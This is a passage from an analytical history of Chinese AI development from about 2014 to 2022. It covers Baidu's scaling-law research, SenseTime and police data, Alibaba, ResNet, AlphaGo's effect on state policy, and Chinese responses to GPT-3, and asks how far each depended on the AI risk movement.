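In December 2017 the Sunnyvale lab published a much more systematic study of scale, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017). It tested translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of graphics-chip time. Two of the researchers, Sharan Narang and Greg Diamos, had also worked on Deep Speech 2.

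For each field, the team took a leading network design and a large data set, shuffled the data, and cut it into slices, each about twice the size of the one before. The smallest might be a thousandth of the whole. They trained networks of various sizes on every slice, kept the size that did best, and measured its error on examples not used in training. Changing the size mattered because a small network eventually stops benefiting from more data. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860.

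In every field the best results followed the same formula:

error = α · m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α is a constant that depends on the task and the design, and β is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls as the data grows. Most earlier theory had predicted a β of −0.5 or −1. The team found values between about −0.07 and −0.35, so the error of real networks fell much more slowly than the theory implied.

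For German-to-English translation β was −0.128. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−0.128, which is 0.915. A system that got 40% of its words wrong would then get 36.6% wrong. To halve the error, the team would have needed 2^(1/0.128), or about 225, times as much data. They had 4.5 million pairs of sentences, so that would be about a billion. The same arithmetic for the other fields gives:

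| Task | β | Fall in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition (Deep Speech 2) | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times |

The rows use different measures of error, and the last column assumes that the curves continue far beyond what the team tested. They cannot continue forever, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. But the differences are large enough to show where more data reduced error quickly, and it did so most slowly in language modelling.

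Better designs started from a lower error but did not change how steeply it fell as data grew. For word prediction, two quite different kinds of network had almost the same β. Researchers could therefore compare designs on a small slice of the data and expect the better one to stay better with more data. The right size of network was also predictable. For word prediction, ten times as much data needed about five times as many parameters.

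### What OpenAI added in 2020

OpenAI's version appeared in January 2020 as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei. It covered only language models, but in much more depth. Baidu's team had varied the amount of data and looked for the best network for each amount, using recurrent networks for language. Kaplan's team used transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and varied the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation. The loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, followed a power law in each, with exponents of about −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for computation.

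OpenAI's exponents are about as small as Baidu's, so they don't show language models improving faster than Baidu thought. With an exponent of −0.050, doubling the computation lowers the loss by only 3.4%.

OpenAI's paper usefully added a way for a company with a given amount of computation to work out how large a model to train and when to stop training. It recommended putting most of any increase in computation into a larger model. Kaplan's team pointed out that their results differed from Baidu's on how much data a larger model needs. In OpenAI's results, a model ten times larger needed only about five and a half times as much data, while in Baidu's the data had to grow faster than the model.

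Later practice fell between the two. Amodei has since told the investment firm a16z that n times the computation calls for about √n times the data and √n times the parameters. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, describes the model as the largest yet by more than a factor of ten, and by the later rule it was too large for its data. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) recounts that an article that spread on Chinese social media that year blamed OpenAI's paper for misdirecting the whole industry for two years. That seems exaggerated, because an oversized model still works and only costs more than necessary.

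### Amodei at Baidu

Amodei joined Ng's group in November 2014 from a Stanford laboratory where he studied proteins in and around tumours. He had decided that biology was too complicated for human researchers alone and that AI might help. The team almost rejected him because he lacked machine learning experience, but changed its mind after Diamos read his code.

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei described what he learned at the lab. His job was to make the best speech recogniser possible, with plenty of data and graphics chips. An academic would have needed a clever new idea, but Amodei could add layers, train for longer or put in more data and see what happened. The results kept improving in the same regular way. He calls this beginner's luck, and says he assumed at first that the pattern held only for speech.

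Amodei changed his mind after leaving Baidu. Shortly before OpenAI started, he met Ilya Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn", which Amodei took to mean that the pattern was general. He then saw the same pattern in other work, including video games and robotics. Radford's first GPT model convinced him that language was the place to apply it, because a network trained only to predict text could learn many other tasks with a little extra training. Around that time, he later told the Dwarkesh Podcast, he set out the general idea in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis".

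The AI risk movement played little part in this research. Amodei told Patel that he had read some of Yudkowsky's writing years earlier and thought it all looked far away, and that AlexNet persuaded him AI was starting to work. Big Technology dates his interest in safety to his time at Google, after Baidu. By 2017 he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky. Friendships like that can take years to form, so he may well have known effective altruists while at Baidu, but neither Amodei's account nor Big Technology's gives them any part in the speech research.

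The lab was interested in scale before Amodei joined. Hannun and colleagues released Deep Speech in December 2014, a month after he arrived, with "Scaling up" already in its subtitle. They thank him for helpful conversations but do not list him as an author. Wu's supercomputer was a separate project, and Hestness and colleagues published the 2017 study about two years after Amodei left. They also cite a 2001 study of text and a 2017 study of images in which other researchers had plotted similar curves. Several groups were getting close to the scaling laws, and one of them would very likely have discovered them before long without OpenAI.

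The lab's scaling research favours independence from the AI risk movement, though it is better evidence about the United States than about China. Baidu supplied the money, the Mandarin recordings and the commercial purpose. The researchers came largely from Stanford and other American institutions, and they worked within a few miles of Google. If Baidu had kept the work in Beijing, it might have taken longer or not happened. But the acceleration claim is about how American AI would have developed without the movement. At Baidu's lab, American researchers funded by an ordinary company, under a chief scientist who dismissed AI risk, found the regularity that OpenAI later relied on.

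Ideas also spread in an unexpected direction, from a Chinese company to a source linked to the AI risk movement. Besides Amodei, OpenAI's 2020 paper had another author from Baidu's lab, Rewon Child, who had worked there on speech recognition.

### Why Baidu did not train a giant language model

At the end of 2017 Baidu knew that language models improved predictably with scale, but it did not build a very large one. Its own measurements gave it some reason not to. Doubling the data improved language models by only 4.5%, compared with 19% for speech models, and Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need significantly more data to become much more accurate. But OpenAI built very large language models even though its scaling exponents were no more favorable.

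Hardware was a more immediate obstacle. The team often ran out of memory on its graphics chips when it tried to train the largest networks on the largest data sets, and its longest runs took six weeks. Spreading a network over more chips would have meant substantially changing the software. The recurrent networks the team used for language were also a poor basis for a huge model. Amodei thinks scaling them would have produced a scaling curve with a different slope, because they have trouble using text from much earlier in a passage. Google had published the transformer only six months before Baidu's study. Baidu had enough income to deal with both problems if it had wanted to.

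Baidu probably saw little reason to spend heavily on larger language models. In its speech system, the language model corrected errors such as "bostin" for "Boston", and the 2017 study likewise presents language models as aids to speech recognition and translation. Slightly better spelling correction would not have justified the price of a supercomputer. Spending that much made sense only if a good enough predictor of text could do many other things, and Radford's evidence for that came out in June 2018. Even in 2020, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, many people expected a model as large as GPT-3 to run into diminishing returns. Ng and Coates had wanted software that could learn without labels, as language models do, but they do not seem to have made the connection.

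Office politics may have contributed too. A profile in Big Technology describes battles over control of the technology, interference from powerful people in China and an exodus of staff, after which the lab fell apart. Ng left in March 2017. The collapse cannot have been as early or as complete as the profile suggests. It places the collapse before OpenAI's founding, but the lab published its main study of scaling two years after that founding. Hestness (2018) was still presenting the lab's scaling results at a conference in San Francisco that September, in *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*.

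Baidu's inaction is some evidence for dependence, because the company had the money, the chips and the scaling curve but still did not commit to scaling up. However, only 14 months passed between its study and GPT-2, after which Baidu could let OpenAI pay for the experiment. Google, which is not Chinese, hesitated too. It had invented the transformer and had more computing power than almost anyone, but according to Big Technology it made little use of the discovery.

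## SenseTime, Alibaba and the state, 2014 to 2019

Baidu did its best deep learning research in California. The next group of successful Chinese AI companies worked mostly in Hong Kong and on the mainland, and sold to phone makers, online shops and police departments. Face recognition is the most useful example, because economists have measured how much government data helped the firms that made it. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. This event is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that Chinese AI developed independently of the AI risk movement, because DeepMind had ties to the movement and many writers think the win made the Chinese government take AI seriously.

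### Face recognition in Hong Kong

In 2014 researchers usually tested face recognition on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people from the internet. A program looks at 6,000 pairs of photographs and decides whether each pair shows the same person. In March, Facebook announced that its deep network, DeepFace, got 97.35% of them right. Tang Xiaoou's group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong had a network called DeepID that did about equally well. Three months later Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification*, reported 99.15% for an improved version, and the group's *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) went slightly further in December:

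| System | Accuracy | Wrong pairs out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFace (Facebook) | 97.35% | 159 |
| DeepID | 97.45% | 153 |
| DeepID2 | 99.15% | 51 |
| People | 99.20% | 48 |
| DeepID2+ | 99.47% | 32 |

The people had an advantage because they could see the whole photograph, while DeepID2 was given only the face. Three of DeepID2+'s 32 errors were mistakes in the test, which gave two different people the same label.

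DeepID2 converts a patch of a face into a list of 160 numbers, and the trick is to make the lists similar for one person and different for two. The team trained the network on two tasks at once. In the first, it had to name the person in a photograph from 8,192 candidates. This separates different people well, but it can leave two photographs of one person, say in daylight and in shadow, quite far apart. The second task therefore compares two photographs directly. If *d* is the distance between their lists of numbers, the network pays a penalty of

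½ *d*² if they show the same person, and

½ max(0, *m* − *d*)² if they show different people,

where *m* is a margin that the training procedure adjusts. With a margin of 10, two photographs of one person at a distance of 4 cost 8 points. Two different people at that distance cost 18, and at a distance of 12 they cost nothing, because they are already far enough apart. The team gave the second task a small weight of 0.05, and the combination beat either task alone.

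No part of the method came from a source linked to the AI risk movement. Yann LeCun's group in New York had devised the penalty years earlier for another purpose, and the final comparison used a statistical model from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. Tang earned a doctorate at MIT and then worked at the Microsoft laboratory, according to Caproasia's *China AI Sensetime IPO in Hong Kong Rising 42%* (2021). His colleague Wang Xiaogang also had an MIT doctorate. As with Baidu, American training mattered a great deal, but the AI risk movement played no part in that training.

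Facebook had about 4.4 million training photographs of some 4,000 people, while the Hong Kong group had only 202,599 photographs, but of 10,177 celebrities. Accuracy kept improving as the researchers raised the number of people in the naming task from 32 to 8,192, and they expected still more people to help. Better network designs helped less. *DeepID3* (2015) tried much deeper networks and, once the wrong labels were fixed, scored 99.52%, the same as DeepID2+. By then the test left little room for improvement, and recognising faces in blurry street video required training on many more faces.

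### SenseTime's customers and investors

Tang's group founded SenseTime in October 2014, four months after the DeepID2 result. Its chief executive, Xu Li, said in the South China Morning Post's *Meet SenseTime, Hong Kong's first hi-tech unicorn that no one's heard of* that the company started with the mainland because demand there was explosive and companies were collecting so much data. By 2017 its customers included the selfie app Meitu, the microblog Weibo, the phone makers Xiaomi and Huawei, and China Mobile. It was also working with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security on a system for verifying people's identities online.

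The funding came somewhat later. SenseTime's *History and Corporate Structure*, a chapter of its 2021 share prospectus, lists every funding round. The table omits two small rounds from 2017. Rounds are dated by their first agreement, and some of the money arrived years later.

| Date | Amount raised | Implied value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | $11 million | $206 million |
| October 2016 | $60 million | $1.1 billion |
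| December 2016 | $335 million | $1.6 billion |
| April 2018 (two rounds) | $606 million | $3.2 billion |
| May 2018 | $644 million | $4.5 billion |
| September 2018 | $654 million | $6.3 billion |
| March 2019 | $575 million | $7.6 billion |

Alibaba led the April 2018 investment in SenseTime. The company's revenue rose from 1.85 billion yuan in 2018 to 3.03 billion in 2019, according to its *Financial Information* chapter. Research cost 1.92 billion yuan in 2019, more than the company's gross profit, so investors were paying for a good deal of it.

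The public sector became a significant source of revenue for SenseTime. The company had sold traffic and security management systems to 21 cities by the end of 2018 and to 47 a year later. But it began developing its main product for cities only in 2017, after selling face recognition to phone makers and app companies. Commercial demand was probably enough to get SenseTime started, and government demand then made it much bigger.

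### What police data added

A face recognition firm wants many pictures of the same people from different angles, and Chinese police forces have them. A firm that wins a police contract can usually use the force's video. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether such firms then make better use of the data in products for private customers, such as software that recognises shoppers in a store.

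The economists identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms and matched them against nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these firms, 1,095 had won at least one. Chinese companies have to register new software with a ministry, which let the economists count what each firm released. They trained a neural network to sort the products by intended customer.

Beraja and colleagues compared two groups of firms that had all won a first police contract, because better firms win more contracts and a comparison with firms that had none would have been misleading. In one group, 387 firms had contracts in prefectures (districts built around a city) with more modern surveillance cameras per resident than the median. The other 532 firms had contracts where cameras were scarcer. Any police contract brings political connections, reputation and cash, so these should largely cancel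 out, and the main remaining difference should be the amount of video.

Allowing for general trends, firms in places with few cameras had each released 5.8 more commercial products three years after the first contract than just before it, while firms in places with many cameras had released 7.7 more. The economists attribute the difference of 1.9 products, a 20.2% increase on the earlier level, to the data. The true difference could plausibly be between 0.8 and 2.9. The same firms also released 2.9 extra products for government customers, so they did not neglect one market for the other. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), David Yang guesses that a firm can put the same algorithm into products for both markets.

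The main weakness of this design is that the firms with more data might have done better anyway. They were older and had more capital, $35 million on average compared with $20 million. But their output had not been growing faster before the contract. The result also held when the economists allowed for each firm's size and age and the value of its contract, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts in a firm's home province.

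Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Nobody observed how much video each firm received, so the number of cameras is a proxy for it. The neural network identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time. Counting products gives a minor shop camera program the same weight as a major advance, although the effect also appeared for video software, which is harder to build.

The total is also fairly small. Multiplying 1.9 by the 387 firms gives about 735 additional commercial products over three years, compared with the more than 33,000 pieces of AI software Chinese firms had already produced by 2014. The 735 covers only the effect of having more police data rather than less. The study cannot show how large the industry would have been if the police had bought nothing, which could matter much more.

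Even so, this is the best-measured independent driver in the Chinese record. *AI-tocracy*, a companion study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local governments bought more face recognition after unrest in their area, and that the purchases then reduced unrest. Officials worried about protests would have wanted the software whether or not anyone in London or San Francisco was worried about AGI. Their demand favoured one narrow kind of AI, though, and police departments had no use for programs that generate text.

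### Alibaba's commercial uses

Alibaba had less need for government data because it recorded what hundreds of millions of people looked at and bought. Its marketplaces hold far more goods than anyone could browse, so much of the business depends on guessing what each customer wants to see. Baidu can choose an advert based on a typed search, but Alibaba often has only the shopper's past behaviour, most of which is irrelevant to any one product.

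In 2017 Alibaba's engineers built a network that weighs a customer's past clicks differently for every advert. If someone has recently looked at swimming goggles, a kettle and a phone case, the network gives most weight to the goggles when it scores an advert for a swimsuit. The engineers borrowed the idea from attention, a technique that translation researchers in Montreal had published in 2014. They reported that in a trial on live traffic that May and June, the network brought up to 10% more clicks and 3.8% more advertising revenue than their previous one. These are Alibaba's own figures, but the company had good reason to measure accurately because it pays for the servers and collects the revenue.

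Logistics offered savings on a similar scale. Alibaba's delivery affiliate, Cainiao, used machine learning to plan routes and assign parcels to carriers. Shoppers placed 812 million orders on Singles' Day, a sales festival, in November 2017. Cutting delivery costs by a tenth of a yuan per order would have saved 81 million yuan on that day's orders.

In October 2017 Alibaba set up a research institute, the DAMO Academy, and promised to spend 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) on research over three years. It planned laboratories in China, the United States, Russia, Israel and Singapore to work on machine learning, chips and quantum computing. The announcement came three months after the government's national AI plan, and Alibaba may have wanted to please Beijing. But it had opened an institute for data science in 2014, and the advertising trial took place before either announcement.

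DAMO later built M6, a very large language model, and Alibaba's cloud business built the Qwen models, but before 2020 the company's language research was less ambitious. In January 2018 an Alibaba program scored 82.44 on a Stanford reading test, where people scored 82.30, and Alibaba presented it mainly as a way to answer customers' questions. The program had to find the answer within a given passage, which is much easier than answering freely. Alibaba had more than enough money to build a model like GPT-3, but its advertising and delivery businesses didn't need one.

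### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Many of the people behind these companies had worked for Microsoft Research Asia, which Kai-Fu Lee set up in Beijing in 1998. Besides Tang, its former staff include Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Zhang Yaqin, who became president of Baidu in 2014. Young Chinese researchers could learn there, without leaving China, how a leading American company did research.

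In December 2015, the laboratory announced an error rate of 3.57% on image recognition in the same ImageNet contest that had banned Baidu. Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun had found a way to train a network with 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. Other researchers had tried adding layers, but beyond a certain depth the networks got worse, even on the examples they were trained on. This was odd because the extra layers could in principle just copy their input, which would not make the results worse.

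The team's solution was to make copying the default. In an ordinary network, a group of layers takes an input *x* and has to produce a whole new output. In their residual network, or ResNet, the layers compute only a correction *F*(*x*), and the network adds the original input back:

output = *x* + *F*(*x*)

If the extra layers don't help, training only has to push their correction towards zero. The shortcut also helps the error signal reach the early layers, since the signal can pass straight through the addition.

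Google's researchers put the same shortcut into the transformer in 2017, so every GPT model has it. DeepMind used residual networks in AlphaGo Zero, a later version of its Go program. Four Microsoft researchers in Beijing had supplied a part that risk-linked sources came to depend on. Like the Baidu scaling study, their work spread from China to the frontier, although an American company had paid for the research and could publish it worldwide.

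All four soon left. Kaiming He, who had been Tang's doctoral student in Hong Kong, went to Facebook in California. Sun and Zhang joined Megvii, a face recognition company in Beijing that competed with SenseTime, and Ren helped start a Chinese self-driving company. At least at the top of the field, more Chinese researchers went to the United States, as He did, than stayed in China. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced a sample of people with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS). About 29% of the sample had taken their first degree in China, but only 11% of the sample worked there and 59% worked in the United States.

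This migration of researchers makes it harder to treat China and the United States as separate cases. Many AI researchers in the United States had been educated in China, and Chinese companies recruited people whom American firms had trained. But salaries, universities and the location of good laboratories drove most of the migration, so it would have happened without the AI risk movement. The migration weakens the claim that China developed AI alone much more than it weakens the claim that China could have developed AI without DeepMind or OpenAI.

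### AlphaGo and the plans that came before it

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, is the strongest example in these years of a source linked to the AI risk movement affecting China. AlphaGo looked ahead using one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. DeepMind trained the networks on human games and then on games the program played against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of that match.

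Go is an ancient Chinese game, and commentators soon called the defeats China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into spending more on science. The evidence that the defeats moved the Chinese government is thinner than the number of citations suggests. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) and Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) all rely on one New York Times article, which quoted two unnamed professors who had advised the government. The professors were well placed to know, but two anonymous accounts are not enough to establish the government's motives.

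The order of events helps. Most of these entries come from Ding, who wrote the study for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | Baidu's Robin Li proposes a state-backed "China Brain" project for AI |
| July 2015 | The government's Internet Plus initiative names AI as one of eleven priorities |
| **March 2016** | **AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol** |
| April 2016 | Three ministries issue a five-year plan for robots |
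| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year plan for Internet Plus and AI |
| July 2016 | The government lists 15 scientific megaprojects for 2030, none of them for AI |
| Late 2016 | A plan for strategic industries puts AI sixth among 69 tasks |
| February 2017 | "AI 2.0", proposed by the Chinese Academy of Engineering, becomes the 16th megaproject |
| **May 2017** | **AlphaGo beats Ke Jie** |
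| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion AI fund |
| July 2017 | The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the national AI plan |

Only the first two entries are definitely earlier than AlphaGo, and neither committed the state to much. The plans of April and May 2016 were probably well advanced by the time of the match, since several ministries rarely agree on a document in a few weeks. The later match with Ke Jie came too late to explain much. By then AI had been a megaproject for three months, and the State Council finished its plan on 8 July, about six weeks after Ke Jie lost.

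Four months after Lee Sedol's defeat, AI was still missing from China's list of scientific megaprojects, which included brain science and quantum communication. Seven months later it was on the list. If AlphaGo was a Sputnik, the reaction took nearly a year, which is quite fast for a bureaucracy but long enough that other causes could have contributed. In October 2016 the White House published two reports on AI strategy, and Ding finds evidence that Chinese planners used American policy as a reference point. The Academy of Engineering had also been studying intelligent cities, big data and manufacturing for some time.

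### The July 2017 plan

The State Council wanted China by 2020 to keep pace with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. Ding calculates that the industry had to grow tenfold in three years to meet that target. China was then to lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

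DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the planners' reasons. Developed countries were making AI a national strategy, and China wanted to seize the initiative. The planners also wanted to respond to an ageing population and slowing economic growth, and thought AI could make industry more productive. They thought it could also help the authorities detect unrest early and maintain social stability, which was why the police had been buying face recognition. They believed China led the world in speech and image recognition, but lacked original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

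This account of China's situation does not mention AlphaGo. The omission is weak evidence about AlphaGo's influence, because a government that had kept the Wuzhen match off Chinese screens was unlikely to cite a defeat by a foreign company as a reason for its policy. Still, nearly every reason in the plan would have applied in 2017 without the Go matches. The plan also cites Internet Plus and the three-year programme as foundations, and Ding concludes that the plan formalised work that companies and local governments had already begun.

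Companies kept much of the initiative afterwards. The planners wanted the market to dominate and firms to choose the technical direction. When the industry ministry wrote more detailed targets for 2018 to 2020, it brought in the 30 leading companies to help. Pan Yunhe, who had championed AI 2.0 at the Academy of Engineering, headed the plan's advisory committee, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*.

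### How much AlphaGo mattered

Specialists disagree more about how to weigh the facts than about the facts themselves. Kai-Fu Lee, by then a venture capitalist, gives AlphaGo the largest role. In *AI Superpowers*, he describes an AI fever that began overnight and "lit a fire" under Chinese technologists, though even he thinks it fell short of the American reaction to Sputnik. Gabriele de Seta, a scholar of Chinese digital culture, sees the ban on broadcasting the second match as a sign of how seriously officials took the first. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) treats the companies as most important because they had invested heavily well before the government set any targets. Ding calls the match a turning point in how China saw AI but traces crucial parts of the 2017 plan to older programmes.

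The evidence that AlphaGo drove Chinese companies' progress is weak. By March 2016, Baidu had been using deep learning for more than three years, Tang's group had overtaken Facebook, SenseTime had paying customers, and the Beijing laboratory had trained ResNet. Government contracts for face recognition had been rising steadily since 2013. Tencent did respond directly to AlphaGo with its own Go program, Fine Art, which won a computer tournament in Tokyo in March 2017, but the program was a small part of its business.

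AlphaGo's effect on investment is less clear. SenseTime's value rose more than fivefold between May 2015 and October 2016, and AlphaGo's victory came in the middle of that period. But the company was also winning customers and had won a video recognition event at ImageNet in late 2015, so investors had other reasons to pay more. Lee says venture capitalists were responding to the government's plan when they put record sums into Chinese AI in 2017, 48% of the world total. But SenseTime had signed its first two funding rounds at billion-dollar valuations before the plan came out. Ding also reports that new AI companies and investment between 2014 and 2016 exceeded those of all earlier years combined. AlphaGo may well have made fundraising easier, and some researchers probably got money sooner because of it, but the earlier technical work could not have depended on it.

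The AI risk movement probably did influence Chinese state policy, through DeepMind's AlphaGo. AlphaGo showed officials what AI could do far more vividly than an ImageNet error rate would have for most ministers, and within a year AI had risen quickly up the list of national priorities. Older programmes, American strategy reports and the companies' success all pushed in the same direction, so a fair guess is that AlphaGo brought the national plan forward by between a few months and a year or two.

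Not all of that should count as the movement's doing. Facebook was also building a Go program in 2015, and somebody would probably have beaten a champion within a few years even if DeepMind had never existed. An earlier plan also didn't necessarily mean earlier progress towards the most capable systems. The planners listed unsupervised learning, which language models use, among the hard problems to solve, but they spread their attention across swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing, robots and much else. When OpenAI released GPT-2 two years later, no Chinese organisation had built a comparable model, despite the plan and the billions of yuan in the industry.

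## Chinese large language models after GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Over the next 19 months, Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, the server maker Inspur and a state-backed institute in Beijing all announced language models with more parameters. No Chinese organisation had tried anything on that scale before. This period is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the AI risk movement made no difference to Chinese AI, because the Chinese teams openly followed OpenAI. Its implications for the acceleration claim depend on how long somebody else would have taken to run the same experiment as OpenAI.

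### What GPT-3 showed and what it cost

Before GPT-3, engineers usually prepared a language model for a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that a big enough model could often do a task without fine-tuning. They typically put 10 to 100 worked examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, before a new question, and GPT-3 continued the pattern with no change to its weights.

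On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score beat those of models fine-tuned for the test that, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. On another set of factual questions, GPT-3 got about 30% right, compared with 4% for GPT-2. It did badly on some other tasks. It could unscramble a word spelled backwards only 0.4% of the time, and it barely beat guessing on a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another.

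OpenAI had achieved GPT-3's capabilities by enlarging a familiar design. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that scale alone had produced them.

The computation is easy to work out. For every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much again, so

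computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million, and that trial runs and failed attempts brought the total to $49 million. The uncertainty range for the total is $15 million to $130 million. Alibaba had promised $15 billion for research in 2017, so the largest Chinese companies could afford even the top of that range.

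### The Chinese models

In December 2020, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tsinghua University released a model with 2.6 billion parameters, which Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, call China's first large-scale pre-trained model. Training took two weeks on 64 Nvidia chips and used roughly one five-hundredth of GPT-3's computation. The academy is a nonprofit founded in November 2018 and sponsored by the national science ministry and the city of Beijing.

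Huawei's PanGu-α, which followed in April 2021 with 207 billion parameters, is the clearest imitation of GPT-3. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) write that they chose the basic design because of GPT-3 and their own preliminary experiments. They also copied OpenAI's way of filtering out low-quality web pages and, like OpenAI, tested the model with several examples, one example or none. They wanted a Chinese model because GPT-3 was trained mostly on English and outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's restricted online service.

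PanGu-α copied an existing idea but was still difficult to build. Its weights alone took up about 750 gigabytes, while a single AI chip had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. Huawei's engineers divided the model's 64 layers into 16 groups of four and assigned each group to a server, where eight chips shared the calculations for each layer. These 128 chips held one copy of the model, and the full cluster of 2,048 could run 16 copies on different text at once. The chips were Huawei's own Ascend processors. The Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the provincial government sponsors, was a partner in the project.

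The settings in Huawei's paper are for a training run of about 400 billion tokens, but Ding and Xiao report that the team stopped after 40 billion. By the formula above, training on 40 billion tokens took about a sixth of GPT-3's computation, though Ding and Xiao's own figures are slightly higher. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that the model was still improving when training ended.

The table shows the main Chinese responses. The last column counts GPT-3's computation as 100%.

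| Model | Released | Months after GPT-3 | Main backers | Parameters | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 11 | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 207 billion, dense | 16–22% |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | 13 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 1.75 trillion, sparse | unpublished |
| M6-10T | October 2021 | 17 | Alibaba | 10 trillion, sparse | at most 18% |
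| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | 17 | Inspur | 245 billion, dense | 112% |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 19 | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 billion, dense | unpublished |

Inspur's Yuan 1.0 is the least famous of these models, but the first that clearly matched GPT-3's training computation. Baidu's Titan may have done so later. Ding and Xiao credit it with about as much computation as GPT-3, but the passage they rely on gives the time a GPT-3-sized run would take on 2,048 Nvidia chips. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) makes clear that Baidu was still training the model when the paper came out.

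Baidu was developing its ERNIE models before GPT-3 and had its own method of improving them, which was to train them on structured facts as well as ordinary text. *ERNIE 3.0* (2021), which preceded Titan by five months, had only 10 billion parameters and took about 7% of the computation used for GPT-3. Baidu would probably have kept enlarging ERNIE without OpenAI, but the jump from 10 billion parameters to Titan's 260 billion is hard to explain without GPT-3. Sun and colleagues cite GPT-3 at the start of their paper as the reason to scale up.

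### Dense and sparse models

Alibaba's model had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but the comparison means very little because GPT-3 is dense and Alibaba's model is sparse. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A sparse model has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network sends each token to only one or a few of them.

Suppose a layer has 512 experts of equal size and each token goes to one. The layer stores 512 times as many weights as a single expert but does hardly any more calculation for each token. Only the parameters that a token uses count in the formula for computation, so engineers can add experts to raise the headline parameter count with little extra computation. The additional experts let the model store more information, but they help much less than the same number of dense parameters would. Baidu's researchers chose a dense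 design because, as far as they knew, no sparse model had yet outperformed the best dense ones.

Alibaba trained its 10-trillion-parameter model on 512 Nvidia chips in about ten days. Even if every chip had run at its theoretical top speed the whole time, the total would have been 5.5 × 10²² operations, less than a fifth of GPT-3's. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021) explain in *M6-10T* that they first trained a network that used the same weights in every layer, which needs far less memory. They then gave each layer its own copy of those weights and continued training, so many of the 10 trillion parameters started out as duplicates. This was clever engineering, and Lin and colleagues were open about wanting to build a huge model on modest hardware.

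Alibaba's approach also came largely from Google, which had built sparse models with 600 billion and then 1.6 trillion parameters. Google's engineers had started working on sparse models before GPT-3, so Alibaba drew at least as much on work that the AI risk movement had not affected as on OpenAI's work when it built M6.

Wu Dao 2.0 got the most attention abroad. English-language reports called it the largest language model ever, ten times the size of GPT-3, and presented it as one system that could do everything from writing to predicting how proteins fold. According to Ding and Xiao, it was a family of separate models, and the Beijing academy never published a paper that clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters. By the time Ding spoke to the magazine Asterisk for *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, nobody talked about it any more.

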